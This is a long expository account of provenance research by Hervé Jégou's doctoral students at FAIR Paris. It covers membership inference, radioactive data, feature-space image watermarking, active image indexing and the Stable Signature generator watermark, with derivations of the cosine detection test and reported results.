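# Hervé Jégou's doctoral students and provenance research at FAIR Paris

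## Before 2018: similarity search, the Rennes connection and the industrial doctorate

Hervé Jégou is a computer vision researcher, best known for methods of searching very large collections of images. From 2015 to 2023 he worked at FAIR Paris, the French site of Facebook's (now Meta's) fundamental AI research laboratory, where he helped supervise several doctoral students. Two of them, Alexandre Sablayrolles and Pierre Fernandez, worked on provenance, which concerns where a piece of content came from or which data a model was trained on. Sablayrolles looked for traces of training data in trained models. Fernandez hid marks that a detector could find in images, and later in the output of image generators. After Jégou left, colleagues extended the work to text and speech.

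Much of the mathematics behind this work, and most of the working relationships, go back to before 2018.

### From compression to image search

Jégou studied at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan and received his doctorate from the University of Rennes 1 in 2005. He describes its subject as error-resilient compression and joint source-channel coding. Compression shrinks a signal by removing redundancy, and channel coding adds some back so that a receiver can recover the message even if part of it arrives damaged. The joint approach designs the two steps together. Watermarking is a closely related problem in which the message is hidden in a picture, and cropping or recompressing the picture adds noise to the channel.

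In 2006 Jégou became a permanent researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, in a Grenoble team called LEAR. He moved to Inria's Rennes centre in 2009. By then he was working on image search, particularly the search for copies. The task is to determine whether a photograph, perhaps cropped, resized or recompressed, is already in a database of millions or billions of images. A program first turns every image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that changes only a little when the image is slightly edited. It can then find altered copies by searching for nearby vectors.

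A billion vectors of a few hundred numbers each take up a lot of memory, and comparing a query with all of them is slow. Product quantization, which Jégou published with Matthijs Douze and Cordelia Schmid in 2011, cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the closest entry in a small codebook. A vector of 128 numbers, which takes 512 bytes in ordinary storage, can shrink to 8 bytes. The search program estimates distances from these codes using small lookup tables, without decompressing the database. *Machine learning and high dimensional vector search* (Douze, 2025) lists quantization among the techniques that vector search took from signal processing, Jégou's first field. Faiss, an open-source library that Jégou started at FAIR, later made this method and many related ones available to other engineers.

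From 2007 to 2009, Jégou took part in RAFFUT, a publicly funded project with the company Advestigo on indexing video for copyright enforcement. This kind of copy detection can establish provenance, but only if the original is in the database. A watermark, a hidden signal deliberately added to content, lets a detector recognise the content without having the original to compare.

Jégou came to FAIR Paris when it opened in 2015 and served first as manager and then as director, according to Kyutai (2023), the Paris laboratory he joined after Meta.

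### The people from Grenoble and Rennes

Most of the names on the later provenance papers belong to people Jégou had worked with for years. Douze worked on image indexing and video search in the Grenoble team from 2005 to 2015, according to Facebook AI's short biography, *Matthijs Douze*. He went to FAIR Paris in November 2015, at first on leave from his post at INRIA. Schmid stayed on the academic side. Jégou's *Selected Publications*, a list that stops in January 2015, has thirteen papers and reports he wrote with both Douze and Schmid, the first of them from the Grenoble years. Sablayrolles, a doctoral student, wrote *Déjà Vu* (2018), on whether one can tell which images a neural network has trained on, with Douze, Schmid and Jégou, who had by then worked together for ten years.

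Jégou's connection in Rennes was Teddy Furon, an Inria researcher who specialises in watermarking. Furon and Jégou co-wrote five titles on the same list, all from 2012 to 2014 and all about search rather than watermarking. They also jointly supervised a couple of undergraduate interns and, from 2014, a doctoral student, Ahmet Iscen. They had therefore already supervised together when Fernandez began a thesis on watermarking with Furon in Rennes and Jégou in Paris. One of Iscen's papers with Furon and Jégou also contains the statistical test that the provenance work would use.

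### How an industrial doctorate works

FAIR Paris trains doctoral students under CIFRE, a French scheme that dates from 1981. The company employs the student, normally for the three years of the thesis. The company and an academic laboratory jointly supervise the research, and a university awards the degree. The ANRT, the association that runs the scheme for the research ministry, must approve each contract.

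A company could make such a thesis difficult by restricting publication. FAIR had a policy of open publication, which the consultancy Asterès compares to a university's in *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a study Meta paid for. The students' joint affiliations appear on their papers. Touvron, Cord and colleagues' *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers*, for instance, lists one doctoral student under both FAIR and Sorbonne University, another under both FAIR and Inria, and Jégou under FAIR alone. The affiliations don't show how much the company supervisor, the academic supervisor and the student each contributed to a result.

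Jégou supervised at least four theses at FAIR on these terms, two of which concern provenance. THOTH's *Activity Report 2019* (2019), the annual report of the Inria team that succeeded LEAR, lists Sablayrolles as a "Facebook CIFRE" student; his academic supervisor was Schmid. His thesis also covers similarity search, where the group had started. Fernandez's thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), is entirely about watermarking. Its acknowledgements open with "So, I hear you want to do watermarking?", a rough translation of a remark Furon made in 2021.

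The other two students, Hugo Touvron and Alaaeldin El-Nouby, worked on other topics. Touvron wrote on the design and training of vision models and defended at Sorbonne University, with Matthieu Cord as director and Jégou as supervisor. SCAI's *ISIS-GRETSI-EEA 2023 thesis prize* (2023) reports that he won that national prize. ISIR, the Paris laboratory that hosts Cord's team, gives his dates as 2019 to 2022. El-Nouby's thesis ran from August 2020 to August 2023. ELLIS's *Object-centric visual retrieval in the wild* lists Ivan Laptev of Inria as his primary adviser and Jégou as his industry adviser. El-Nouby's own CV adds Natalia Neverova of FAIR, and it gives his research topics as vision transformers, self-supervised learning, image retrieval and compression, with nothing on watermarks or tracing data. Fernandez's acknowledgements thank a "Hugo" and an "Alaa", very probably these two, so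 the students knew one another. Provenance was one line of research among several in Jégou's group and, judging by the number of theses, took up about half of his supervision.

### Some terms

Provenance research on models is either passive or active, depending on whether someone altered the data before training. Membership inference is passive. The investigator tries to decide whether an example, such as a photograph, was in a model's training set, using only whatever trace ordinary training leaves. Active methods include radioactive data, Sablayrolles's second main subject, which its owner marks so that a model trained on it carries a detectable trace.

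An investigator with white-box access can see the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. With black-box access, the investigator sees only the model's outputs, such as its score for each possible label, or its loss, which measures how wrong it is on a given example.

Either way, the investigator gets a score and has to say how surprising it is. The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least this high if no mark were present. It is not the probability that no mark is present, which also depends on how common marked items are. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that a detector wrongly flags. If the p-values are right, a detector that flags every item with a p-value below 0.01 will wrongly flag 1% of unmarked items.

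In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) complained that existing membership inference methods could indicate that an image was in the training set, but without any level of statistical significance. To do better, they needed a score whose behaviour in the absence of a mark they could calculate exactly.

### The cosine test

The score they used is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. One vector comes from the image or model being tested. The other is the carrier, a secret direction that the person doing the marking has drawn at random. Marking pushes the first vector towards the carrier, so the test requires knowing how large a cosine would arise by chance between a fixed vector $v$ and an unrelated random direction $u$.

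To draw a direction at random in $d$ dimensions, draw $d$ independent numbers $G_1, \dots, G_d$ from the standard bell curve and divide the resulting vector by its length. All directions are then equally likely. For that reason it does no harm to turn the axes until $v$ lies along the first one, and the cosine becomes simply the first coordinate of $u$:

$$c = \frac{G_1}{\sqrt{G_1^2 + \dots + G_d^2}}$$

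The mean is 0, because $G_1$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. That is the variance of $c$. A typical chance cosine is thus on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which gets smaller as the dimension grows.

The exact tail takes one more step. The condition $c^2 \ge \tau^2$ is the same as

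$$\frac{G_1^2}{G_2^2 + \dots + G_d^2} \ge \frac{\tau^2}{1-\tau^2}$$

and the ratio on the left, multiplied by $d-1$, follows a standard distribution from statistics, the F-distribution with 1 and $d-1$ degrees of freedom. Its tail is known. Half of the cases with a large $c^2$ have a positive $c$, so for any threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1

$$P(c \ge \tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - I_{\tau^2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)\right]$$

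Here $I_x(a,b)$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, the share of the area under the curve $t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}$ between $t=0$ and $t=1$ that lies to the left of $x$. Any statistics package will compute it.

Suppose the vectors have 512 dimensions and a test gives a cosine of 0.1. The standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044, so the result is about 2.26 standard deviations above the mean, and the formula gives a p-value of about 0.012. The same cosine would not be significant in three dimensions, where the p-value would be 0.45, but in 2,048 dimensions the p-value would be about three in a million.

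Geometrically, the vectors whose cosine with $v$ is at least 0.1 fill a cone around $v$ with a half-angle of about 84 degrees. A half-angle of 90 degrees would cover half of all directions, but in 512 dimensions this cone holds only 1.2% of them, because almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to $v$. A slight push towards the carrier can therefore stand out, even if it leaves the two vectors almost perpendicular.

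A p-value of 0.012 would still be useless for collections as large as those Jégou's search methods handled. Among a billion unmarked images, a detector with a cosine threshold of 0.1 would raise about 12 million false alarms. The threshold would have to be about 0.26 to reduce the expected number to one.

The derivation is in *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* (2014, journal version 2017), by Iscen, Furon, Vincent Gripon, Michael Rabbat and Jégou. To speed up search, they divided the database vectors into groups of $n$ and summarised each group by a "memory vector", in the simplest version the sum of its members. The program compares a query with the memory vectors first, then opens only the groups that score highly. Deciding whether to open a group is a hypothesis test. If the query is unrelated to everything in the group, its product with the sum has mean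 0 and variance of about $n/d$, whereas if it is a near-copy of one member, the mean rises to the cosine between the two. With one vector per group, this is the cosine test above. On a collection of 97.6 million images, using a refined version of the sum and grouping similar images together, they matched the results of exhaustive search with 12% of the vector operations.

Sablayrolles and his co-authors cite this paper for the formula, but the equation they print gives $I_{\tau^2}$ alone. That cannot be a tail probability, because it rises with the threshold, and in the example above it would give 0.98. The version in Iscen and colleagues is correct. In search, the formula only approximates the false positive rate, because Iscen and colleagues assumed "for the sake of analysis" that unrelated queries spread evenly over the sphere, and real image features do not quite do this. In provenance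 testing, the tester draws the carrier evenly over the sphere and in secret. If nobody used the mark, the carrier is independent of the vector under examination, so the formula holds exactly whatever that vector is.

That guarantee covers only false alarms. The formula does not predict how far a mark will raise the cosine after someone crops the image, or after a network trains on it among a million others, so researchers had to measure this by experiment.

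## 2018 to 2021: Sablayrolles and the detection of training data

Sablayrolles began his CIFRE doctorate in 2017. THOTH's report names Douze as a third supervisor, alongside Schmid and Jégou, and all four co-wrote each of the papers on training data that followed. Sablayrolles also continued to work on similarity search. In 2019 he worked with Guillaume Lample, Jégou and others on a language model with a very large memory, whose entries it retrieves by nearest-neighbour search. A 12-layer model with this memory outperformed a 24-layer model without it and ran twice as fast.

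### What a network can memorise

In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles and colleagues began by measuring how many images a network can memorise when it has no other task. They picked $n$ images at random from a pool of $N$ and trained a network to answer "in" for those and "out" for the rest. A random choice has no pattern to learn, so the network has to store the list somehow. Writing the list down takes

$$C(n) = \log_2 \binom{N}{n} \approx n \log_2\frac{N}{n} + \frac{n}{\ln 2}$$

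bits. For 10,000 images out of 15 million, that is about 120,000 bits, or 12 per image. Assuming that a network can hold roughly one bit per parameter, they expected it to fail once $C(n)$ passed its number of parameters. Accuracy did fall around that point, though gradually. A small network with 300,000 parameters could identify 20,000 images with 90% accuracy.

That number halved with data augmentation, which also matters in everything that follows. Augmentation is the routine practice of randomly mirroring or shifting each training image so that the network rarely gets exactly the same picture twice.

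Duplicates would have spoiled the experiment, since one copy of a picture could be "in" and another "out". The group removed them with Faiss, its own search library, and found that almost a tenth of the 79 million images in one collection were near-copies. In the full ImageNet collection, one picture of a flower appeared under 72 labels.

The paper also describes a way to detect cheating on ImageNet, whose standard benchmark has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for validation. The validation labels are public, so a competitor could train on some of those images and report an inflated score. To detect this, the paper compares a model's confidence on the validation images with its confidence on the test images, whose labels are not public. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and gives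 a p-value for it. If the model was trained on neither set, the gap should be small.

With 10 of the 50 validation images per class leaked into training, the p-value was below $10^{-4}$ for both networks tested, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. With 5 per class, it was 0.068 for ResNet-18 and 0.014 for VGG-16, and Sablayrolles and his coauthors considered both results inconclusive. The test, which pools thousands of images, is passive but still gives a p-value because the benchmark supplies a comparison set of the same kind that nobody has trained on.

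Single images were harder to detect, particularly when part of the network was missing. Engineers often take a trained network, keep the lower layers and retrain the top for a new task. Sablayrolles and his colleagues rebuilt the missing top layers using public images, then ran their attack on the rebuilt network. On a ResNet-101 trained without data augmentation, they could tell training images from other images 73.4% of the time when only the final layer was missing, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when the last block of layers was missing too.

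They also reported that no known attack did substantially better with access to every layer than with access to the final output alone, which they found counterintuitive. They saw the same in their own preliminary experiments.

### Why the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, offered an explanation. Yann Ollivier, also at Facebook, joined the four as an author.

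Suppose an investigator has a model with parameters $\theta$ and wants to know whether example $z_1$ was in its training set. Each example $z_i$ in a pool has a membership variable $m_i$, which is 1 with probability $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the same training set can lead to many different $\theta$. The authors assumed that

$$P(\theta \mid z_1,\dots,z_n,m_1,\dots,m_n) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^n m_i\,\ell(\theta,z_i)\Big)$$

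where $\ell(\theta, z_i)$ is the loss on example $z_i$. Parameters with a low total loss on the training set are thus more likely, and the "temperature" $T$ sets how much more. As $T$ goes to 0, training always ends at the minimum.

Now suppose the investigator knows which of the other examples were members. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $z_1$ was a member are the prior odds, $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, times the probability of getting $\theta$ with $z_1$ in the training set, divided by the probability of getting it without. The losses on all the other examples appear in both probabilities and cancel. Taking logarithms leaves

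$$\log \text{odds} = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \frac{\tau(z_1) - \ell(\theta,z_1)}{T}$$

with

$$\tau(z_1) = -T\log\int e^{-\ell(t,z_1)/T}\,p(t)\,dt$$

Here $p(t)$ is the distribution of parameters for models trained on the other members but not on $z_1$, so $\tau(z_1)$ is roughly the loss expected on $z_1$ from a model not trained on it. The optimal rule compares the actual loss with that threshold. If the two are equal, the investigator learns nothing about whether $z_1$ was in the training data. With even prior odds and $T=1$, a loss 2 below the threshold gives odds of $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, that it was, a probability of 88%.

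This formula depends on the model under investigation only through $\ell(\theta,z_1)$, since the threshold is an average over hypothetical models. In practice the investigator doesn't know the other members and must also average over possible training sets, giving more weight to those that fit the model well. But under the same assumption, that fit depends on $\theta$ only through the losses on those other examples. White-box access therefore gives no advantage to someone who can already obtain the loss on any example.

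The theorem depends on an assumed distribution of the weights. Real networks train by stochastic gradient descent for a limited number of steps, with no guarantee that the final weights follow that distribution exactly. The theorem also concerns an ideal attack, since nobody can compute $\tau(z_1)$ for a real network. One of the paper's experiments tested an attack that does use the weights on logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution. The attack checks whether the weights have moved in the direction in which training on $z_1$ would push them. With 400 images it was right 57.0% of the time, against 54.4% for a plain threshold on the loss. Weights can therefore help an investigator who has no good estimate of $\tau(z_1)$. This is consistent with the theorem, because the plain threshold is a crude version of the optimal rule. The attack doesn't carry over to neural networks,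 because two networks can compute the same function with quite different weights.

Using the same framework, Sablayrolles and colleagues showed that if training is differentially private, meaning that any one example can change the probability of the resulting model by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$, then the membership probability is at most $\lambda + \epsilon/4$. With even prior odds and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an attacker's confidence that an example was in the training set could rise from 50% to at most 50.25%.

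### One threshold or many

Sablayrolles and his colleagues tried two practical versions of the rule on neural networks. The simpler one uses a single threshold for all examples, and the investigator needs only the loss. The other estimates a separate threshold for each example, because a very easy picture will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Estimating these thresholds requires training more networks, some with the example and some without.

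Sablayrolles and his colleagues compared a single threshold with per-example thresholds on a small network and 15,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled pictures. The single threshold correctly identified whether an image was in the training set 77.1% of the time. The per-example thresholds were right 77.6% of the time but required training 30 extra networks. The gain was small because the estimated thresholds clustered around one value. An earlier method by Shokri and colleagues had reached 73.9%, and guessing "member" whenever the model classified an image correctly had given 69.4%.

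On ImageNet they used only the single threshold. The figures below show the threshold's accuracy when half the test images are members, with the accuracy of the simple guess in brackets.

| Augmentation during training | ResNet-101 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% (76.3%) | 90.8% (77.4%) |
| Mirroring, small shifts | 77.4% (69.5%) | 79.5% (71.3%) |
| Mirroring, full random crops | 68.0% (65.4%) | 64.3% (63.8%) |

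The last row is closest to how people train such networks in practice, and there the threshold barely improves on the simple guess for VGG-16. All of these numbers had already appeared in *Déjà Vu*, where Sablayrolles and colleagues credited the loss threshold to earlier work by Yeom and colleagues. For ImageNet, the 2019 paper gave a reason for the method but did not improve the results.

### Radioactive data

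If ordinary training leaves too weak a trace, the owner of the data can add a stronger one before publishing it. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles and colleagues argued that an ordinary image watermark wouldn't work because a network doesn't learn patterns that don't help it classify. They therefore gave each class its own mark, so that the mark on a photograph of a dog is a small extra clue that it shows a dog.

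The owner starts with an already trained network $\phi_0$, which turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $\phi_0(x)$, and draws a random carrier $u$ of length 1 for each class. To mark an image, the owner looks for a slightly different image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$-(\phi_0(\tilde x)-\phi_0(x))^\top u + \beta_1\|\tilde x - x\|_2 + \beta_2\|\phi_0(\tilde x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2$$

The first term rewards movement along the carrier. The other two, with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, penalise changes to the pixels and to the features as a whole. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels instead of the network weights. Every colour value has a hard limit, and the program rounds the values to whole numbers every ten steps. Because whoever trains on the image will probably crop it, the owner minimises the average loss over random crops.

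The marked images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a standard measure of distortion) of 42 dB. This means colour values, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, typically changed by about 2, which is invisible. The labels stayed correct, so checking them would not reveal the marks.

The last layer of a classifier has one vector $w$ per class and chooses the class for which $w^\top\phi(x)$ is largest. Each training step adds a weighted sum of feature vectors to $w$. Marked images add a little of the carrier $u$ to that sum, so $w$ gradually moves towards $u$. If the features stay fixed, the owner can apply the cosine test to $w$ and $u$.

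A network trained from scratch has its own features, $\phi_t$, whose coordinates need not correspond to those of $\phi_0$. The owner therefore uses unmarked images to fit a matrix $M$ by least squares so that $\phi_t(x) \approx M\phi_0(x)$. If $W$ is the matrix whose rows are the class vectors, then $W\phi_t(x) \approx WM\phi_0(x)$, so the rows of $WM$ are class vectors in the old feature space, where the carriers are. (The paper prints the regression in reverse, as $\phi_0(x) \approx M\phi_t(x)$, which would require the inverse of $M$ in the next step.) If nobody trained on the marked data, the carriers are independent of both $W$ and $M$, so the cosine formula still holds exactly, and a poor fit can hide a mark but not make a false detection more likely.

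This gives one p-value per class, and Fisher's method combines them. When no mark is present, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that $-\ln p$ exceeds $s$ is $e^{-s}$. Adding up $k$ independent values of $-\ln p$ gives a total $S$ whose tail is also known:

$$P(S \ge s) = e^{-s}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{s^j}{j!}$$

In the earlier example, a cosine of 0.1 in 512 dimensions had a p-value of 0.012. If ten classes each give that p-value, $s = 10 \times 4.42 = 44.2$ and the combined p-value is about $1.4\times10^{-10}$. Multiplying the ten p-values would give $6\times10^{-20}$, which overstates the evidence. The product of ten p-values is small even when there is no mark (typically about 0.00006).

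ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so by the same arithmetic, an average cosine of only about 0.006 per class (an angle of 89.7 degrees) would typically be enough for a combined p-value of $10^{-4}$.

### Results on ImageNet

The paper's main result is for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with 1% of its images marked. With random cropping, the p-value was below $10^{-4}$, and the network's accuracy changed by no more than it does between two ordinary training runs. With central crops only, the p-value was 0.22, which is no evidence that the network was trained on marked images. So augmentation strengthens this mark, although it weakens membership inference. The paper speculates that the crops look varied to the network while their features all shift towards the same carrier.

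Marks made with a ResNet-18 were also detectable in networks with other architectures. The table gives the p-values Sablayrolles and colleagues report for each share of training images marked.

| Network tested | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | $10^{-6.9}$ | $10^{-12.3}$ | $10^{-50.2}$ | $10^{-131.1}$ |
| DenseNet-121 | $10^{-5.4}$ | $10^{-11.6}$ | $10^{-41.2}$ | $10^{-138.4}$ |
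| VGG-16 | $10^{-2.1}$ | $10^{-4.5}$ | $10^{-13.0}$ | $10^{-33.3}$ |
| ResNet-18, via distillation | $10^{-1.6}$ | $10^{-3.1}$ | $10^{-13.6}$ | $10^{-34.2}$ |

With 1% of the training images marked, the test on VGG-16 does not reach a p-value of $10^{-4}$, although the abstract names VGG-16 among the architectures tested. The method also did less well on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. The researchers marked these photographs using a network trained on ImageNet, and needed to mark 10% of them to get a p-value of $10^{-3.3}$.

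As a check, Sablayrolles and his coauthors ran the detector on two public models that had not been trained on marked data, and got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51. Two models are too few to confirm a false positive rate, but the formula guarantees it.

All of these tests require the model's weights. With black-box access, the owner can compare the model's loss on marked and unmarked versions of images, and a lower loss on the marked ones suggests that the model trained on them. This test needed about 20% of the training data to be marked. Below that, the loss was lower on the unmarked versions. With distillation, the owner trains a second network to imitate the black-box model's scores, then tests that network's weights. This lowers the requirement to 2%, as the last row of the table shows.

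*Radioactive data: tracing through training* does not consider an informed adversary. It assumes that whoever trains the model treats the marked images like any others, and concedes that analyzing the feature space "would likely reveal the marking direction". It describes the mark as resilient only to "blind attacks such as architectural or training changes" and calls the method a proof of concept.

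### Membership inference as evidence

Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much membership inference would prove in a dispute over training data. When half the images are members, accuracy depends only on the difference between the share of members that an attack flags and its false positive rate. The 68.0% accuracy for ResNet-101 with full augmentation means a difference of 36 percentage points. An attack that flagged 36% of members and no non-members would have this accuracy and provide excellent evidence. The accuracy would be the same if it flagged 96% of members and 60% of non-members, but the evidence would be nearly worthless. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 for judging membership inference at low false positive rates, where these two attacks would perform very differently.

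The loss threshold is probably closer to the bad case. In the logistic regression experiment, Sablayrolles and colleagues had noticed that a high loss is a good sign that an example is not a member, while a low loss can mean either that the model trained on the example or that the example is easy. Per-example thresholds address this ambiguity. Sablayrolles returned to the idea with Lauren Watson, Chuan Guo and Graham Cormode in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, which *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) cites.

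Even with better thresholds, it is hard to know an attack's false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues argue against treating the attacks as proof in a position paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Research on the attacks has continued, and *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) cites both that paper and the 2019 theorem.

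A p-value is hard to compute because it describes what would happen if the accusation were false. For a passive test, that requires knowing what score the example would get from the same developer's model, trained in the same way on the same data minus that example. An outsider can't produce such models without knowing the rest of the training data and the training procedure. The outsider could instead compare the disputed examples with others that the model certainly didn't train on, but then any difference between the two groups, such as their age or subject, can be mistaken for membership. The validation test in *Déjà Vu* avoids this problem only because a benchmark comes with a suitable comparison set, which a photographer or a newspaper usually doesn't have.

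With radioactive data, the owner draws the carriers at random, and so knows the false positive rate without knowing anything about the developer. The p-values in randomised experiments likewise come from the experimenter's random assignment of treatments rather than from a theory about the patients.

The owner must choose the carriers before seeing the model and be able to prove it, for example by depositing them with a third party. Otherwise, the owner could pick the class vector itself as a carrier and get a cosine of 1. A low p-value also isn't evidence of how the mark got into the model. Marks survive distillation, so a developer might have picked one up by training on another model's outputs. The method can't help with data that its owner has already published unmarked. For that data, membership inference is still the available option, despite its weaknesses.

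## 2021 to 2023: Fernandez and the marking of images and image generators

Pierre Fernandez first came to FAIR Paris as an intern. In the acknowledgements of the doctoral thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, Fernandez thanks "Alexandre S.", evidently Sablayrolles, for an introduction to watermarking. Furon at Inria Rennes and Douze and Jégou at FAIR supervised the thesis, which is dated January 2025.

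Furon brought the statistics of watermark detection and of "traitor tracing", which is working out which customer leaked a copy. Douze and Jégou brought their experience of image search, including how a large index affects feature vectors. Fernandez thanks Furon for technical guidance and for the mathematics on Inria's whiteboard, Douze for a steady presence, and Jégou for an ability to identify research directions, noting that Jégou left midway. The authorship of the seven papers behind the thesis is consistent with this account. Furon co-wrote all seven, Douze five, and Jégou the three earliest, which date from December 2021 to March 2023. Fernandez is the first author of those three.

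### Marking an image through its features

In 2020 Vedran Vukotić, Vivien Chappelier and Furon watermarked images using an ordinary image classifier. Their method uses gradient descent to change the pixels slightly until the network's feature vector for the image falls inside a secret cone. In *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021), Fernandez, Sablayrolles and colleagues kept this method but used a self-supervised network, applied random edits while marking, and added a way to hide a message.

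To hide only a mark, the owner draws a random carrier $a$ of length 1 in the feature space, which has 2,048 dimensions. The detector flags an image with feature vector $x$ if

$$|x^\top a| > \|x\|\cos\theta$$

This describes two opposite cones, so the false positive rate is twice the tail of the one-sided cosine test, or $1 - I_{\cos^2\theta}(\tfrac12, \tfrac{d-1}{2})$. A rate of one in a million requires a cosine of about 0.108, or a $\theta$ of about 83.8 degrees.

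Starting from the original image $I_o$, the marking program looks for an image $I$ that minimises

$$\lambda\left[\|x\|^2\cos^2\theta - (x^\top a)^2\right] + \text{MSE}(I, I_o), \qquad x = \phi(T(I))$$

The bracket is negative inside the cones and becomes more negative as $x$ moves towards their axis. The second term is the mean squared change to the pixels. $T$ is a random rotation, crop, blur or resizing. The program draws a new one at each of 100 steps so that the mark also works on edited copies.

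Almost every part of this method also appears in radioactive data: the random carrier, the gradient descent on pixels, the averaging over random crops and the cosine test. The main difference is that the detector examines the image, whereas the test for radioactive data examines the weights of a model trained on it. Sablayrolles worked on both, but the 2021 paper does not cite radioactive data, and it credits the framework to Vukotić, Chappelier and Furon. The similarities may come as much from older work on watermark detection and on adversarial examples (small pixel changes that fool a network) as from any direct borrowing.

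The new network came from DINO, a training method that Jégou had helped to develop at FAIR. DINO is self-supervised, meaning that it trains a network without labels, by teaching it to give matching outputs for different crops and colourings of the same picture. Fernandez and his co-authors expected this to suit watermarking better than classification, which teaches a network to discard whatever does not help it choose a label. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the detector found the mark in 97% of images after a 25-degree rotation, compared with 54% when a classifier was used. After blurring, the figures were 99% and 4%, although only the self-supervised network had been trained on blurred images. For crops that kept a tenth of the picture, they were 39% and 6%. On the 1.28 million unmarked photographs of ImageNet, the detector raised one false alarm, about what the formula predicts.

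To hide a message of $k$ bits, the owner draws $k$ carriers at right angles to one another and writes each bit $m_i$, as $+1$ or $-1$, into the sign of $x^\top a_i$. The marking program then minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\left(0,\ \mu - m_i\,x^\top a_i\right)$$

alongside the pixel term. It stops pushing on a bit once that bit has the right sign by a margin $\mu$. With 30 bits and changes too small to see, Fernandez and colleagues misread 0.1% of bits in unedited images, 3.3% after the rotation and 20.8% after heavy JPEG compression. Even the 3.3% spoiled 43% of whole messages. An error-correcting code would help, but detecting a mark is plainly easier than reading a message.

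The method needs no special training and works at any resolution, but it is slow because it optimises each image separately. It also relies on a network that anyone can download. In 2024 Vitaliy Kinakh, Fernandez and others described an attack that copies such a mark onto another image.

### Making copies easier to find

Ten months after the watermarking paper, *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of pixel optimisation to the search for copies, Jégou's original subject. Before publishing an image, a platform alters it slightly so that its own search index will find edited copies more reliably. The method has no secret key and hides no message.

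The index sorts feature vectors into 4,096 buckets, each built around a typical vector, then compresses each feature vector to 8 bytes with product quantization. A search checks only the bucket nearest to the query. If an edit moves a copy's vector into a different bucket from the original's, the search misses the original, no matter how loose the matching threshold is.

Let $x$ be the original's vector and $q$ the approximation that the index stores, so that compression causes an error $e = x - q$. An edit then shifts the copy's vector by some amount $s$. The search program measures the squared distance between the copy's vector, $x + s$, and $q$, which is

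$$\|e+s\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + \|s\|^2 + 2\,e^\top s$$

The platform cannot control $s$, which depends on what other people do to the picture. It can shrink $e$ by adjusting the pixels until the image's vector lies close to $q$, which also moves the vector away from the edge of its bucket. This takes ten gradient steps, or about 40 milliseconds per image. The program puts most of the change where the eye is least sensitive, and the average PSNR is nearly 44 dB. The entry in the index stays the same, so a platform can "activate" some images and leave the rest unchanged.

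In a collection of a million images, the top result was the right original for 75% of edited copies, up from 45%, averaged over a range of edits. (The abstract gives a gain of 40%.) The share rose from 28% to 92% after a strong increase in brightness, but only from 14% to 29% after a crop and from 13% to 32% after a mixture of one to four random edits.

These gains depend on a crude index, which Fernandez and colleagues chose to show the effect. Opening 16 buckets instead of one raised the average to 79% without altering any image. On a more accurate index that used 32 bytes per image, activation added only two points, from 92% to 94%. Activation therefore mainly saves memory and search time, and only for a platform that controls the images before release and knows which network and index it will use. Fernandez and colleagues argue that it is more robust than watermarking because it reinforces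 structure already present in the image. Crops are an exception. For crops that keep half the image, Fernandez reports in the thesis that watermarking achieved about eight times the recall of ordinary copy detection, whereas activation roughly doubled it.

### Building the mark into a generator

By 2022, the pictures that platforms wanted to trace increasingly came from image generators. Stable Diffusion, released openly that year, added a watermark to each picture after generating it, but users could turn this off by disabling one line of source code. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues changed the generator itself so that every picture it produces already contains the watermark. Guillaume Couairon, a doctoral student at FAIR and Sorbonne University, had worked on editing images with diffusion models.

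A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image. In training, an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each with a few numbers. To generate an image, the model denoises such a grid, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the result into the final image. Stable Signature changes only the decoder, so it also works for editing, upscaling and filling in missing regions, and the mark remains if a developer retrains the denoising part for a new purpose.

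The method has two stages. In the first, the provider trains two networks with an existing method called HiDDeN. One network hides a random 48-bit message in a photograph, and the other, the extractor $\mathcal{W}$, reads it back after random crops, resizing and compression. Training takes about a day on eight GPUs. The provider then keeps only the extractor.

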